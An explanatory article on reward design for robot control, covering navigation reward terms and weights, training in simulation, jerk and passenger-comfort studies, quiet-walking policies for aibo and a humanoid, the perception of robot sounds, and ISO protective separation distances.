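# Human feedback for robot control when comfort, quiet and social acceptability are hard to write as a reward

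## How a robot is given an objective

In human feedback methods for robot control, people judge a robot's behaviour, and engineers turn those judgements into the numerical objective from which the robot learns. Engineers use these methods mainly for qualities that are hard to measure, such as whether a delivery robot moved smoothly and quietly, or whether the people in the corridor felt safe and found its behaviour appropriate. A computer can't check these as easily as it can check whether the robot reached the right door.

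Robots have moved among the public since the late 1990s, when museums in Germany and the United States ran the tour guides RHINO and MINERVA. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) describes these as the first attempts to build social awareness into robot navigation. Some navigation methods follow fixed rules, for instance by modelling people and obstacles as sources of a repelling force. More recently, learned controllers have become widespread, and most need a score to learn from.

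### From sensor reading to wheel speed

*EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) describes a simulated robot similar to a small two-wheeled one that might carry parcels along office corridors. Its main sensor is a lidar, which uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest surface in each direction. Software reduces each lidar sweep to 30 distances, adds the positions of the goal and of one nearby person, and passes these 34 numbers to the policy, the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. Here the policy is a neural network that outputs a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning speed of up to half a revolution per second in either direction.

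A motor controller then converts the two numbers into wheel speeds. If the wheels are 0.3 metres apart, a command to drive at 0.4 metres per second while turning left at one radian per second means 0.25 metres per second for the left wheel and 0.55 for the right. The cycle starts again a fifth of a second later. It takes little computation, even when the policy also has to find people in the lidar readings. The policy in *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) does this, and it took about 20 milliseconds per decision on an ordinary laptop processor.

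Engineers call the situation at one moment a state and the pair of speeds an action. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions.

Before training, the policy's outputs are more or less arbitrary, and the robot is as likely to head for the wall as for the door. Reinforcement learning changes this by repeated trial. The robot runs with its current policy, a reward function gives it a number for each moment of behaviour, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions which led to high totals become more likely. Then the robot runs again. The total that training tries to maximise is the return,

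$$R = \sum_t \gamma^t r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards count for less. The discount matters more than it might seem to. De Heuvel and colleagues set it to 0.98 per step in *EnQuery*, so a reward of 20 for arriving counts as about 6 at the start of a 12-second trip and about 4 at the start of a 16-second one. That is already some pressure to hurry, before anybody has written a term about time.

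### The reward function, term by term

A typical navigation reward appears in de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*. It is a sum of six terms:

$$r = r_{goal} + r_{time} + r_{collision} + r_{timeout} + r_{loop} + r_{jerk}$$

The goal term adds a fixed amount when the robot reaches its goal, and the time term subtracts a little at every step. The collision term subtracts a fixed amount if the robot hits something, and the timeout term does the same if the robot runs out of steps. The loop term penalises a path that crosses itself. The last term penalises jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, which is high when a robot lurches or brakes suddenly. Each term has a weight that sets how much it counts relative to the others.

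For *EnQuery*, the researchers trained four policies to behave differently from one another. Some of them drove in circles, so the researchers added the loop term to penalise this. Hand-written rewards often grow this way, with a new term for each misbehaviour that somebody happens to notice.

To see what a weight does, suppose the parcel robot has to cross a lobby where one person is standing. The numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting. The robot gets a reward of 20 for arriving and loses 0.5 for each second it takes. None of the three trajectories involves a collision. "Total jerk" is the jerk added up over the run, in arbitrary units.

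| Trajectory | Time | Total jerk | Score at jerk weight 0.05 | Score at jerk weight 0.2 | Score at jerk weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line with a late swerve | 12 s | 30 | **12.5** | 8 | −136 |
| Wide curve begun early | 16 s | 10 | 11.5 | **10** | −38 |
| Parked until a 60-second limit | 60 s | 0 | −30 | −30 | **−30** |

At the lowest weight, the straight line with the swerve is the best of the three options. Between 0.1 and 4.2 the wide curve is best, and above 4.2 staying put is best. Only the weight differs between columns, while the robot and the lobby stay the same. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Adaptive and Explainable Deployment of Navigation Skills via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately use this effect. They train a family of policies under a wide range of reward functions to get a range of driving behaviours, and a second policy picks among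 them.

A robot penalised too heavily for how it moves may never learn its task. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani, 2026) trained simulated robot arms on four tasks, giving the task terms of the reward a weight of $1-w$ and the behaviour terms (smooth commands, low jerk, low effort) a weight of $w$. With $w$ at 0.25, success averaged 62.1 per cent under two standard learning algorithms. Training on the task alone first and then phasing in the behaviour terms raised that to 97.6 per cent. At 0.75, success ended near zero with both approaches because the penalties discouraged exploration so much that the arms never learned the task. If the weight is too low, the behaviour terms have no real effect on training. Phasing in the behaviour terms helps a good deal, but somebody still has to find a workable weight.

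Designers have not converged on one set of weights for a navigation reward. *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists goal, collision and time as the essential components and notes that their weights vary across the literature. Multiplying every weight by the same factor leaves the ranking of trajectories unchanged, so the weights are best compared as ratios. In *EnQuery*, the reward for arriving equals the penalty for about 17 collisions (20 against 1.2). In *From Seeing to Experiencing* (2025), it equals the penalty for ten (2,000 against 200). Van Der Meer and colleagues set it equal to the penalty for two collisions with a person or twenty with an obstacle. Freitag and colleagues dropped the collision penalty for their mobile robot because in their tests it mainly hindered exploration. These differences probably have less effect than the ratios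 suggest, since a crash usually ends the run and so forfeits the arrival reward anyway.

The reward in Van Der Meer and colleagues also includes a term for social comfort. When the gap between the robot and a person is below 0.2 metres, each quarter-second step incurs a penalty of half the shortfall multiplied by 0.25. At a gap of 10 centimetres the penalty is 0.05 per second so, ignoring discounting, the robot could travel that close to somebody's leg for 20 seconds before the penalty cancelled the reward for arriving. Gaps above 0.2 metres incur no penalty, although the paper's evaluation uses 0.5 metres as the distance to keep. In simulation, the main version of the policy still kept more than 0.5 metres away for about 90 per cent of its path. Jerk is among the paper's measurements but not in its reward, which encourages smooth paths only through a small penalty on fast turning.

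### Why training happens in simulation

Reinforcement learning takes a very large number of trials, and the early ones go badly, which makes it unsuitable for an occupied corridor. Freitag and colleagues trained their mobile robot for a million steps. At five decisions a second, that would take about 55 hours of uninterrupted driving on a real floor, plus the time spent carrying the robot back to the start. After this training, the standard algorithms still reached the goal in only 52.4 per cent of runs on average, and the rest ended in a collision or a timeout.

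*Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), a report on the company's own simulator, gives the general reasons for training in simulation. Physical data is slow and expensive to collect, and the rare events that matter most, such as high-speed collisions or unpredictable crowds, endanger equipment and people. Simulation can also speed up training. Isaac Gym, the simulator's predecessor, cut training for complex tasks from days to hours by running the whole process on a single graphics processor. Van Der Meer and colleagues needed about 27 hours on one graphics card. They spent 20 hours on learning to detect people in simulated lidar scans, then ten minutes on copying an existing planner and seven hours on reinforcement learning.

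A simulator replaces the real world in the sense-and-act loop. It receives the commanded speeds, computes where everything will be an instant later and produces the next sensor readings. It contains the shapes and masses of objects, a physics engine that computes motion and contact, and models of the motors and sensors, usually with some artificial error. Van Der Meer and colleagues, for example, add random noise to their simulated lidar and overwrite some readings with the maximum range, as if the laser had missed.

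Simulators leave out many physical effects. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of them treat robot bodies as rigid, though real frames bend and vibrate under load. Simulators also use simplified formulas for contact and friction. Few model the drop in battery voltage that weakens a motor during rapid acceleration, or the wear that loosens joints over months. A policy can score well by exploiting such errors and may then fail on a physical robot. Engineers can vary the simulator's physical parameters during training so that the policy tolerates errors in them (domain randomization), which helps with quantities the simulator already represents.

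People are the hardest part to simulate. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans are typically simple agents with preset motion patterns and basic reactions. In de Heuvel and colleagues' interface study, the person in the scenes stands still. Van Der Meer and colleagues' pedestrians yield to one another and slow down fairly realistically, but they cannot see the robot during training. The researchers chose this so that the policy would have to do all the avoiding, which is sensible if the worry is collision. It also means that in seven hours of reinforcement learning, no simulated pedestrian flinched or stepped aside because of the robot.

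### Three ways of stating an objective

The most direct way to state an objective is to write it as a formula. A formula takes little compute and can be inspected, but anything its author leaves out has no effect on the reward. With demonstrations, a person steers the robot and the policy learns to imitate the result. This can capture habits that the person could not put into words, but it takes skilled effort and covers only the situations shown. With comparisons, a person watches two trajectories and says which is better. This takes no expertise, but each answer carries so little information that fitting a reward model (a function that reproduces people's judgements) takes many of them.

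Comparing trajectories takes time. In the interface study by de Heuvel and colleagues, 31 participants each judged 25 pairs of trajectories in each of three viewing formats, giving 2,325 answers in all. Each session lasted about an hour, including questionnaires. Answering repeated queries also takes effort and causes fatigue, which is one reason the same group designed *EnQuery* to get more information from each one.

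The three methods combine easily. Van Der Meer's training uses ten minutes of imitation, with a planner as the demonstrator, followed by a written reward. In *Demonstration-Enhanced Adaptive Multi-Objective Robot Navigation*, De Heuvel, Sethuraman and Bennewitz (2024) argue that a fixed reward cannot follow a user whose preferences change from day to day or place to place. Their policy accepts new weights for its objectives while it runs, including one for how closely to follow the demonstrations. It therefore needs no retraining when preferences change, though someone still has to decide which objectives get a weight. They tried it on two physical robots.

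### Comfort on paper and comfort in the corridor

How much an objective helps the people around a robot depends partly on whether comfort can be written into it. Distance and jerk are easy to put in a formula, but they are proxies for what people feel, and a robot can do well on both and still be a nuisance. Complaints about pavement delivery robots, for instance, often concern trips that would count as successes if scored only on reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

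The other question is whether comfort, once an objective captures it, carries over from simulation to hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's performance gap as the difference between its expected return in simulation and in the real world, using the same reward function for both. This is the right measure if the reward function contains everything that matters, but otherwise the gap can be zero even when the robot makes people nearby uncomfortable. For example, a robot with whining motors may reach every door on time and without a collision, just as it did in a simulator that had no sound.

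## Smooth and quiet motion: jerk, vibration and sound

Smoothness looks like an easy quality to score, since a robot's own sensors supply the numbers. The six-term navigation reward in the previous section does it with a penalty on jerk. If $v$ is speed, $a$ acceleration and $j$ jerk, then

$$a = \frac{dv}{dt}, \qquad j = \frac{da}{dt} = \frac{d^2v}{dt^2}.$$

A passenger feels acceleration as a push from the seat and jerk as a change in that push. When a train pulls away hard but evenly, acceleration stays high for several seconds, while jerk is high only when the push begins and ends.

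Vibration is repeated back-and-forth movement, so it always involves jerk. If acceleration swings between $+A$ and $-A$ at $f$ cycles per second, the peak jerk is $2\pi f A$. A buzz at 10 cycles per second with an acceleration of only 0.5 m/s² therefore has a peak jerk of about 31 m/s³. A rough floor could cause this much jerk even when the robot's policy commands a constant speed.

Action oscillation is rapid back-and-forth change in the policy's commands from one control step to the next. Suppose the parcel robot's commanded speed alternates between 0.40 and 0.44 metres per second every 0.2 seconds. If the wheels follow, the body shakes 2.5 times a second with a jerk of about 2 m/s³. A heavy robot may hardly respond, so its body moves smoothly while its motors push back and forth. A penalty on the body's jerk misses this oscillation, which is one reason engineers often also penalise differences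 between successive commands.

### One stop, two ways

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 m/s and has to stop in about a second. With constant braking, the deceleration rises from zero to 1 m/s² in 0.05 seconds, stays there, and falls back to zero over the last 0.05 seconds. The jerk during each ramp is 1/0.05 = 20 m/s³, and the stop takes 1.05 seconds.

The alternative is to build the deceleration up gradually and release it gradually, following a raised cosine:

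$$d(t) = \frac{v_0}{T}\left(1 - \cos\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right).$$

Here $v_0$ is the starting speed and $T$ is the duration. The deceleration averages $v_0/T$, so the robot comes to rest at time $T$. The deceleration peaks at $2v_0/T$, and its rate of change, the jerk, peaks at $2\pi v_0/T^2$. For a one-second stop from 1 m/s, these peaks are 2 m/s² and about 6.3 m/s³. The robot loses little speed during the gentle beginning and end, so it has to brake harder in the middle.

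| Stop from 1 m/s | Peak deceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) | Jerk added up over the stop | Squared jerk added up over the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant braking | 1 | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Raised cosine | 2 | 6.3 | 4 | 20 |

Whether the raised cosine or constant braking scores better depends on how the reward function penalises jerk. The raised cosine scores better on peak jerk and squared jerk, but constant braking scores better on the sum of absolute jerk over time, because that sum depends only on how far the deceleration rises and falls.

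Estimated jerk also depends on how often the robot measures its speed. The parcel robot's control cycle lasts 0.2 seconds, so a 0.05-second ramp fits inside a single step. If the reward function estimates jerk from speeds logged once per cycle, the peak is at most 4.7 m/s³ for constant braking and at least 5.2 m/s³ for the raised cosine, so the abrupt stop looks smoother even by peak jerk.

### Which stop is more comfortable

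The most direct evidence comes from de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They sat 23 people in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform and gave each 136 short pushes forwards, backwards and sideways. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s² and peak jerk went up to 15 m/s³. Participants kept their eyes closed and rated the discomfort of each push relative to a reference push set at 100. Afterwards they assigned numbers to seven labels from "Excellent" to "Terrible".

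Discomfort rose with peak acceleration for 22 of the 23 participants. The researchers used the ratings to estimate the highest peak acceleration that fits each label. The values below are for a smooth, sinusoidal push with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³.

| Label | Forwards (m/s²) | Backwards, as in braking (m/s²) | Sideways (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Very good | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
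| Good | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| So-so | 1.23 | 1.13 | 0.98 |
| Bad | 1.89 | 1.79 | 1.64 |
| Very bad | 2.12 | 2.02 | 1.87 |
| Terrible | above 2.12 | above 2.02 | above 1.87 |

On this scale, constant braking at 1 m/s² is "So-so", while raised-cosine braking, which peaks at 2 m/s², is "Very bad" and nearly "Terrible". So the raised-cosine stop looks worse for a seated passenger, even though its peak jerk is a third of that of the constant-braking stop.

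Jerk itself had a small effect, and on average it was the opposite of what designers usually assume. Higher jerk went with less discomfort for 12 participants and more discomfort for six. At a fixed peak acceleration, a push with higher jerk is also shorter, and some participants said that the strongest jolts were over too quickly to bother them. The experiment can't separate the effect of jerk from the effect of duration, so it doesn't show that people enjoy jerk. The two stops above last about equally long, so constant braking has no advantage in duration and the comparison depends on acceleration.

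That still leaves a large margin. In the whole-group regression, an extra 1 m/s² of backward acceleration adds about 2.5 points of discomfort on the seven-point scale. For the raised cosine to cause less discomfort, each extra m/s³ of jerk would have to add about 0.19 points, and the estimated effect was −0.05. The main reason for caution is that a jerk of 20 m/s³ lies outside the tested range. De Winkel and colleagues also left out block-shaped braking, which occurs when a driver stamps on the pedal, and they say they cannot rule out that higher jerk increases discomfort.

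A robot can usually avoid this dilemma by taking slightly longer to stop. With 0.2-second ramps at the start and end of constant braking, instead of 0.05-second ones, the deceleration still peaks at 1 m/s², but the jerk drops to 5 m/s³, below that of the raised cosine. The stop then takes 1.2 seconds and 0.6 metres, about 8 centimetres more than with the shorter ramps.

### Standards and published limits

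One method in ISO 2631, the international standard on how vibration and shock affect the body, filters acceleration by frequency and takes its root mean square, a kind of average. This suits long exposure to vibration, such as a ride over cobbles, but it predicted ratings of short pushes poorly in an experiment by de Winkel and colleagues. It accounted for about 24 per cent of the variation in a typical participant's ratings, while the standard's separate shock model accounted for 61 per cent and the researchers' own regression for 75 per cent. Both of the better models depend heavily on peak acceleration. According to the standard, the same vibration can be unacceptable in one situation and exhilarating in another.

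A second standard, ISO 22179, covers cruise control that works down to a standstill. It allows braking of 3.5 to 5 m/s² and a negative jerk of 2.5 to 5 m/s³, depending on speed. Braking that hard is well within the "Terrible" range in the table above. De Winkel and colleagues note that the standard gives no empirical basis for its numbers.

Published jerk limits differ by about a factor of ten. A 1976 survey of public transport set the limit of acceptable jerk at 2.94 m/s³. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a limit of 0.9 m/s³. *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) mentions a limit of 2.5 m/s³ but adds that experiments point to lower acceptable levels. Part of the difference comes from signal processing, because researchers usually smooth acceleration data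 before computing jerk, which removes the sharpest peaks. In a study of Swedish trains that de Winkel and colleagues review, the jerk threshold moved from 0.42 to 1.18 m/s³ when the analysis used a different filter, so a jerk limit is of little use unless its author also specifies how to measure jerk.

A jerk limit meant for cars can make a robot slow to stop. A robot moving at 1 m/s with jerk limited to 0.9 m/s³ would need at least 2.1 seconds and just over a metre to stop, which is a lot in an office corridor.

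Tests in real cars suggest that people find different gentle stops about equally comfortable. For *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024) put 36 people in the driver's seat of an automated VW Golf on a closed track. The car braked in one of three ways. One reached a deceleration of 1.0 m/s² in a single step, with a jerk of 0.6 m/s³. The other two imitated a chauffeur, who eases off the accelerator, coasts for about two seconds and then brakes, and they peaked at 1.0 and 1.5 m/s². All three averaged above 6 out of 7 for comfort, and the differences between them fell just short of statistical significance.

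When participants ranked the three, however, they put the softer chauffeur profile first significantly more often than the harder one, which some of them called "sporty" or "jerky". The ranking showed a difference that the scores had missed, which is some support for asking people to compare behaviours when the differences are small. Even in the ranking, though, the softer profile did not significantly beat single-step braking.

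Findings on jerk conflict in the wider literature. Horn and colleagues cite earlier driving studies in which it mattered more than acceleration, and others in which a gradual, human-like braking profile peaking at 0.81 m/s² was less popular than a quicker one peaking at 1.35 m/s². Participants thought the gradual braking started too soon, and low jerk doesn't make up for a car slowing for no visible reason.

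Engineers nevertheless tend to treat jerk as a settled measure of comfort. *A Nonlinear Constrained Optimization Framework for Comfortable and Customizable Motion Planning* (2013) brought the idea to mobile robots from research on cars, trains and lifts, and proposes limiting both acceleration and jerk. *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections* (2025) bases its jerk penalty partly on a 2023 study, apparently de Winkel's, which it cites as finding a strong linear correlation between jerk and ride quality. It also penalises acceleration, for which the evidence is stronger. The six-term navigation reward has a jerk term but no acceleration term, so it could push a robot towards the raised-cosine profile when passengers would prefer constant braking.

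Almost all of this research concerns people sitting in a vehicle, who tolerate more acceleration and jerk than people on their feet. In the Swedish rail research, walking passengers tolerated the least, followed by standing passengers and then seated ones. A parcel robot has no passenger, and people in the corridor see its jerk without feeling it. Ride-comfort thresholds are a starting point for such a robot, but they don't measure how its motion looks from outside.

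### Standing still and stopping in an emergency

Low jerk is only useful if the robot is also doing its job. A parked robot has zero jerk and zero acceleration, so it scores perfectly on smoothness. In the lobby example in the previous section, parking became the best option once the jerk weight was high enough.

A jerk penalty also strongly rewards a robot for going slowly. If the robot follows the same path in twice the time, its speeds halve, its accelerations fall to a quarter and its jerk falls to an eighth. A policy can therefore achieve most of the available improvement without learning to steer smoothly. To see whether a new policy moves more smoothly, one should compare it with the old one at the same speed.

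A low-jerk stop is the wrong behaviour in an emergency because it removes too little speed at the start. If somebody steps out 30 centimetres ahead of a robot moving at 1 m/s, the robot must immediately decelerate at 1.67 m/s² or more to stop in time. After a fifth of a second, constant braking at 1 m/s² has removed 17.5 per cent of the speed, while the one-second raised cosine has removed only 5 per cent.

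In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated cars. They trained driving policies on recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. With no comfort limits, the policies could go from full braking to full throttle in a tenth of a second, and they exceeded the limits of even aggressive human driving on well over a quarter of their steps. The researchers then restricted the policy at every step to actions within chosen limits on acceleration and jerk.

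| Limits on acceleration and jerk | Reached the goal | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.74% | 0.48% | 0.25% |
| Aggressive human driving | 96.89% | 1.65% | 0.71% |
| Comfortable for seated passengers | 92.73% | 2.27% | 1.15% |

The limits removed nearly all of the uncomfortable motion. Rothenhäusler and colleagues describe the loss in performance as small, which is fair for arrivals under the aggressive limits. It is harder to accept for collisions, which more than tripled under the aggressive limits and rose almost fivefold under the comfortable ones. They reply that the unrestricted policies avoided some collisions through last-second swerves that no passenger would accept. That is a good reason to distrust the 0.48 per cent as a forecast for real cars, but a weaker one for ruling out violent manoeuvres altogether, since most passengers would presumably prefer a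 hard jolt to a crash.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that when comfort limits are expressed as a penalty in the reward instead of as fixed limits, the best policy will still break them whenever avoiding a crash is worth more than the penalty. They consider this a weakness because comfort is never guaranteed, but in an emergency it is the behaviour one wants. A sensible compromise might be to enforce comfort limits in ordinary driving and lift them when a collision is close, though this requires defining "close".

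### Why simulated robots are silent

A reward function can use acceleration and jerk directly because simulators compute them, but most robot simulators don't model sound. A footstep makes noise because the foot, leg and floor vibrate and push on the surrounding air, and a rigid-body simulator models neither these vibrations nor the air.

The simulator's time steps are also too long to capture most audible sound. In *Learning Quiet Walking for a Small Home Robot*, Watanabe, Miki and colleagues (2025) used a simulator that advances 400 times per simulated second, so it cannot represent oscillations above 200 cycles per second. Human hearing extends to about 20,000. To train a quiet robot in such a simulator, engineers need a proxy, a quantity the simulator does compute that rises and falls with the noise.

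### Teaching aibo to walk quietly

Watanabe and colleagues at Sony and ETH Zurich worked on aibo, Sony's dog-like home robot, whose owners had complained that it walked too loudly. The researchers used foot contact velocity, the speed at which a foot hits the ground, as their main proxy for noise. A foot of mass $m$ landing at speed $v$ has kinetic energy $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$, some of which becomes sound, so their reward function penalises the square of the contact speed. It also includes smaller penalties for sudden changes in the joints and in the tilt of the body, which often accompanied loud steps.

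The policy sends commands to the 12 leg joints 100 times per second. It sets each joint's target angle and how stiffly the joint holds it, so a leg can soften just before it lands and stiffen again to carry weight. Switches under the feet detect contact with the ground.

At first the researchers applied the full noise penalties from the beginning of training. Either the training never settled or the robot learned to stand still, which is as quiet as a robot can be. The reward function made standing still fairly lucrative. Its term for following speed commands is

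$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^* - v\rVert^2}{0.06}\right),$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ the actual one. If the command is to walk at 0.1 m/s, a robot that doesn't move still collects 85 per cent of this term. At 0.2 m/s it collects 51 per cent. An untrained robot that tries to walk will stamp and fall, so it gains little from trying and pays heavily in penalties.

The solution was a two-stage curriculum. In the first stage, the contact-velocity penalty has a weight of 5 and the robot learns to walk, even if noisily. Once it follows speed commands well enough, the weight rises to 25 and the two smaller noise penalties double. At the higher weight, a foot that lands at 0.4 m/s incurs a 4-point penalty, while following commands perfectly adds at most 2 points to the reward. By then the robot can already walk, so it can reduce the penalty by landing more softly.

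Two other variants of the training worked less well. Keeping the first-stage weights throughout gave about half of the noise reduction. Without the foot switches, the robot fell often at the start of the quiet stage and then stopped walking, perhaps because it could not detect when to stiffen its legs.

In simulation, the mean contact velocity was 0.417 m/s for an ordinary learned policy and 0.123 m/s for the quiet one. Kinetic energy scales with the square of speed, so each landing under the quiet policy carries very roughly a tenth as much energy. The researchers then ran both policies on a physical aibo, along with two controllers hand-tuned by Sony's engineers, one for normal walking and one for quiet walking. They recorded the sound with a microphone in the robot's head, about 10 centimetres from its feet. All four controllers got louder as the robot walked faster, and the learned quiet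 policy was the quietest of the four at the speeds compared.

This is good evidence that the training method works on aibo, but weaker evidence that contact velocity is a good proxy for real footstep noise. Within this study, support for the proxy rests mainly on two policies, and the quiet one also had lower joint and body accelerations. The physical argument still makes the link plausible. Contact velocity does not capture motor and gear noise, which the researchers judged less dominant than the footsteps.

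The quietest policy coped worst with slopes. The researchers had each controller climb a slope half a metre long within 20 seconds and increased the angle until it failed. The ordinary learned policy, which was the loudest, managed 7 degrees, the steepest of any. Landing a foot softly depends on knowing roughly where the ground is, and a hard stamp probably works better on unexpected terrain.

The trade-off between quiet and climbing may be weaker than those two policies suggest. When the researchers trained the quiet policy on bumpier simulated ground, with height differences of up to 3 centimetres instead of 1, it climbed about as well as the loud policy and was still the third quietest of all the controllers. That version looks like the better product for a home with doorsteps and thick rugs.

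### A quieter humanoid

Hu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *QuietWalk*, used a different proxy, penalising the force between foot and floor on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Because force sensors are noisy and fragile, they fitted the robot with sensing insoles only temporarily, to train a neural network to predict the vertical force on each foot from the movements of the joints. They also required the predictions to obey the equations of motion. The predictions accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in force on walks not used in training. Without this requirement, the figure was 39 per cent for the left foot and 67 per cent for the right.

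The reward function subtracts a multiple of the summed squares of the two predicted forces. This penalty is lowest when the robot stands with its weight spread evenly over both feet, and putting all the weight on one leg doubles it. This penalty also favors standing still, and Hu and colleagues again started with a small penalty and raised it gradually.

They tested the robot at 1.2 m/s with bare feet on concrete, carpet, wood and a yoga mat. Averaged over the four floors, the mean noise level was 82.30 dBA (decibels adjusted for the ear's sensitivity to different pitches), compared with 89.47 dBA for an ordinary learned policy. The loudest moments fell from 104.28 to 99.30 dBA. A drop of 7.17 decibels leaves about a fifth of the sound power, but it would seem only about 40 per cent quieter to a listener, by the usual rule of thumb that 10 decibels less sounds half as loud.

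The absolute levels are a poor guide to what somebody in the room would hear, because the microphones sat on the robot's legs, 15 centimetres above the ground, and were not fully calibrated. The researchers present the numbers only for comparison within the same set-up. The robot's factory controller and the quiet policy differed by 4.17 decibels on average, and the researchers' wording implies that the factory controller was quieter. If so, training greatly improved on a noisy starting point but did not match the manufacturer's engineers, although it had done so on aibo.

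The study also doesn't show whether force is a better proxy than contact velocity, because it has no policy trained on contact velocity for comparison. It does show that noise depends on shoes and flooring as well as policy. With the same quiet policy, the noise differed by nearly 20 decibels between the loudest combination, high heels on wood, and the quietest, athletic sneakers on a yoga mat. Soft shoes are probably the first thing to try for making a humanoid quieter at home.

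### Loudness and annoyance

Both walking studies measured sound with microphones, and neither asked listeners what they thought. How much a sound annoys someone depends on its loudness (how strong it seems), but also on its pitch, what it means to the listener, and whether the listener is trying to sleep.

Consequential sounds are the incidental noises of a machine's motors, gears and feet, as distinct from the beeps and speech that designers add on purpose. Allen, Drummond and Kulić (2024), in *Robots Have Been Seen and Not Heard*, studied how these noises affect people's view of a robot. According to Monash University's summary of this research, *Augmenting Consequential Sounds Produced by Robots for Improved Human Robot Interaction*, people who heard such sounds reported more distraction and more negative feelings, such as anxiety, and were less willing to share a space with the robot,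 which supports making robots quieter.

The same group's work also shows that a simple loudness penalty would wrongly treat silence as best. *Sound Judgment* (Allen, Drummond and Kulić, 2025) examines the properties of robot sounds. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* (2025) describes an experiment by the group in which 182 people watched videos of five robots, with or without the robots' sounds. Participants largely disliked loud and high-pitched sounds, but they preferred clear, informative sounds to silence because these helped them predict what the robot was for and where it was going. They were reacting to videos, however, and someone who lives with the robot might tire of even an informative hum.

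Adding sound can also make a robot more likeable. In *Music Mode* (2023), participants experienced a robot with only its mechanical noise, with composed "robotic" sounds, and with orchestral music that followed its movements. They liked the robot more and thought it more intelligent when its movements were turned into music. *Exploring Consequential Robot Sound* (2021) cites earlier research in which people rated machine noise more favourably when music masked it. A reward function that only penalised decibels would give a robot a lower score for adding music.

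Silence also has a practical drawback, because a person who cannot see a robot may need to hear where it is. *Auditory Localization and Assessment of Consequential Robot Sounds* reviews an earlier experiment in which people generally located a robot more accurately when it played an artificial warning sound of the kind used on electric cars than when it made only its own mechanical noise. *Exploring Consequential Robot Sound* cites a study in which added sounds helped people find a hidden robot faster but also annoyed them more. When a parcel robot comes up behind somebody in a corridor, some annoyance may be acceptable if the sound keeps the robot from startling them.

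## Safety margins and the feeling of safety

A robot that startles somebody in a corridor may never have been close to hitting them. Physical safety is about how likely the robot is to hurt someone, and how badly. Engineers protect it with a safety margin, the distance, time or force kept in reserve between the robot's behaviour and harm. Perceived safety is how safe a person near the robot feels. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, count protection from threatening movement as part of a worker's safety. But most research is about physical safety, including most of the 121 studies that Sárosi (2025) reviewed in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*.

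A robot can be physically safer than another but feel less safe. Suppose one robot drives at 1 m/s and brakes to a standstill in 0.3 seconds, while another has soft padding and drives at 0.5 m/s but takes 2 seconds to brake to a standstill. Both need 0.1 seconds to react before braking, so the fast robot needs 25 centimetres to stop and the slow one needs 55. If each reacts when it is 30 centimetres from the shins of a person standing still, the fast robot stops without touching them, and the slow one hits them at about 0.35 m/s. Most people would presumably be more afraid of the fast one.

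### How far away is far enough to stop

Factories have dealt with this problem for a long time, because some robot arms there share floor space with workers. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for such robots, defines a protective separation distance. This is the smallest gap at which the robot can still come to rest before a person reaches it. Himmelsbach and colleagues give the formula:

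$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

The first three terms cover movement. The person can keep walking for $T_r + T_s$ seconds, where $T_r$ is the robot's reaction time and $T_s$ its stopping time. The robot keeps its speed for $T_r$ seconds and then slows down for $T_s$ seconds. The last three terms cover the limits of the sensors. For a person walking towards the fast robot at 1.6 m/s, the terms are as follows.

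| Term | What it covers | Value for the fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | The person's movement while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| $S_r$ | The robot's movement while it reacts | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | The robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| $C$ | How far a body part can reach into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | Depends on the sensor |
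| $Z_d$ | Error in the person's measured position | Depends on the sensor |
| $Z_r$ | Error in the robot's own position | Depends on the robot |

The total is 0.89 metres plus the last three terms. The value for $S_s$ assumes steady braking, as does the simplified formula in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*. That paper puts $Z_r$ at about a tenth of a millimetre for a robot arm, though a mobile robot's position estimate is usually far less accurate. If, for example, the sensor can miss an outstretched arm of 0.85 metres, and the position estimates for the person and the robot are each off by up to 5 centimetres, the distance grows to 1.84 metres.

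The person's own walking makes up 72 per cent of the 0.89 metres, so a robot that takes a long time to stop needs a large distance even if it moves slowly. The padded robot has to allow for 2.1 seconds of walking, so its distance is 3.91 metres before the sensor terms are added, more than four times that of the robot that rushes at people.

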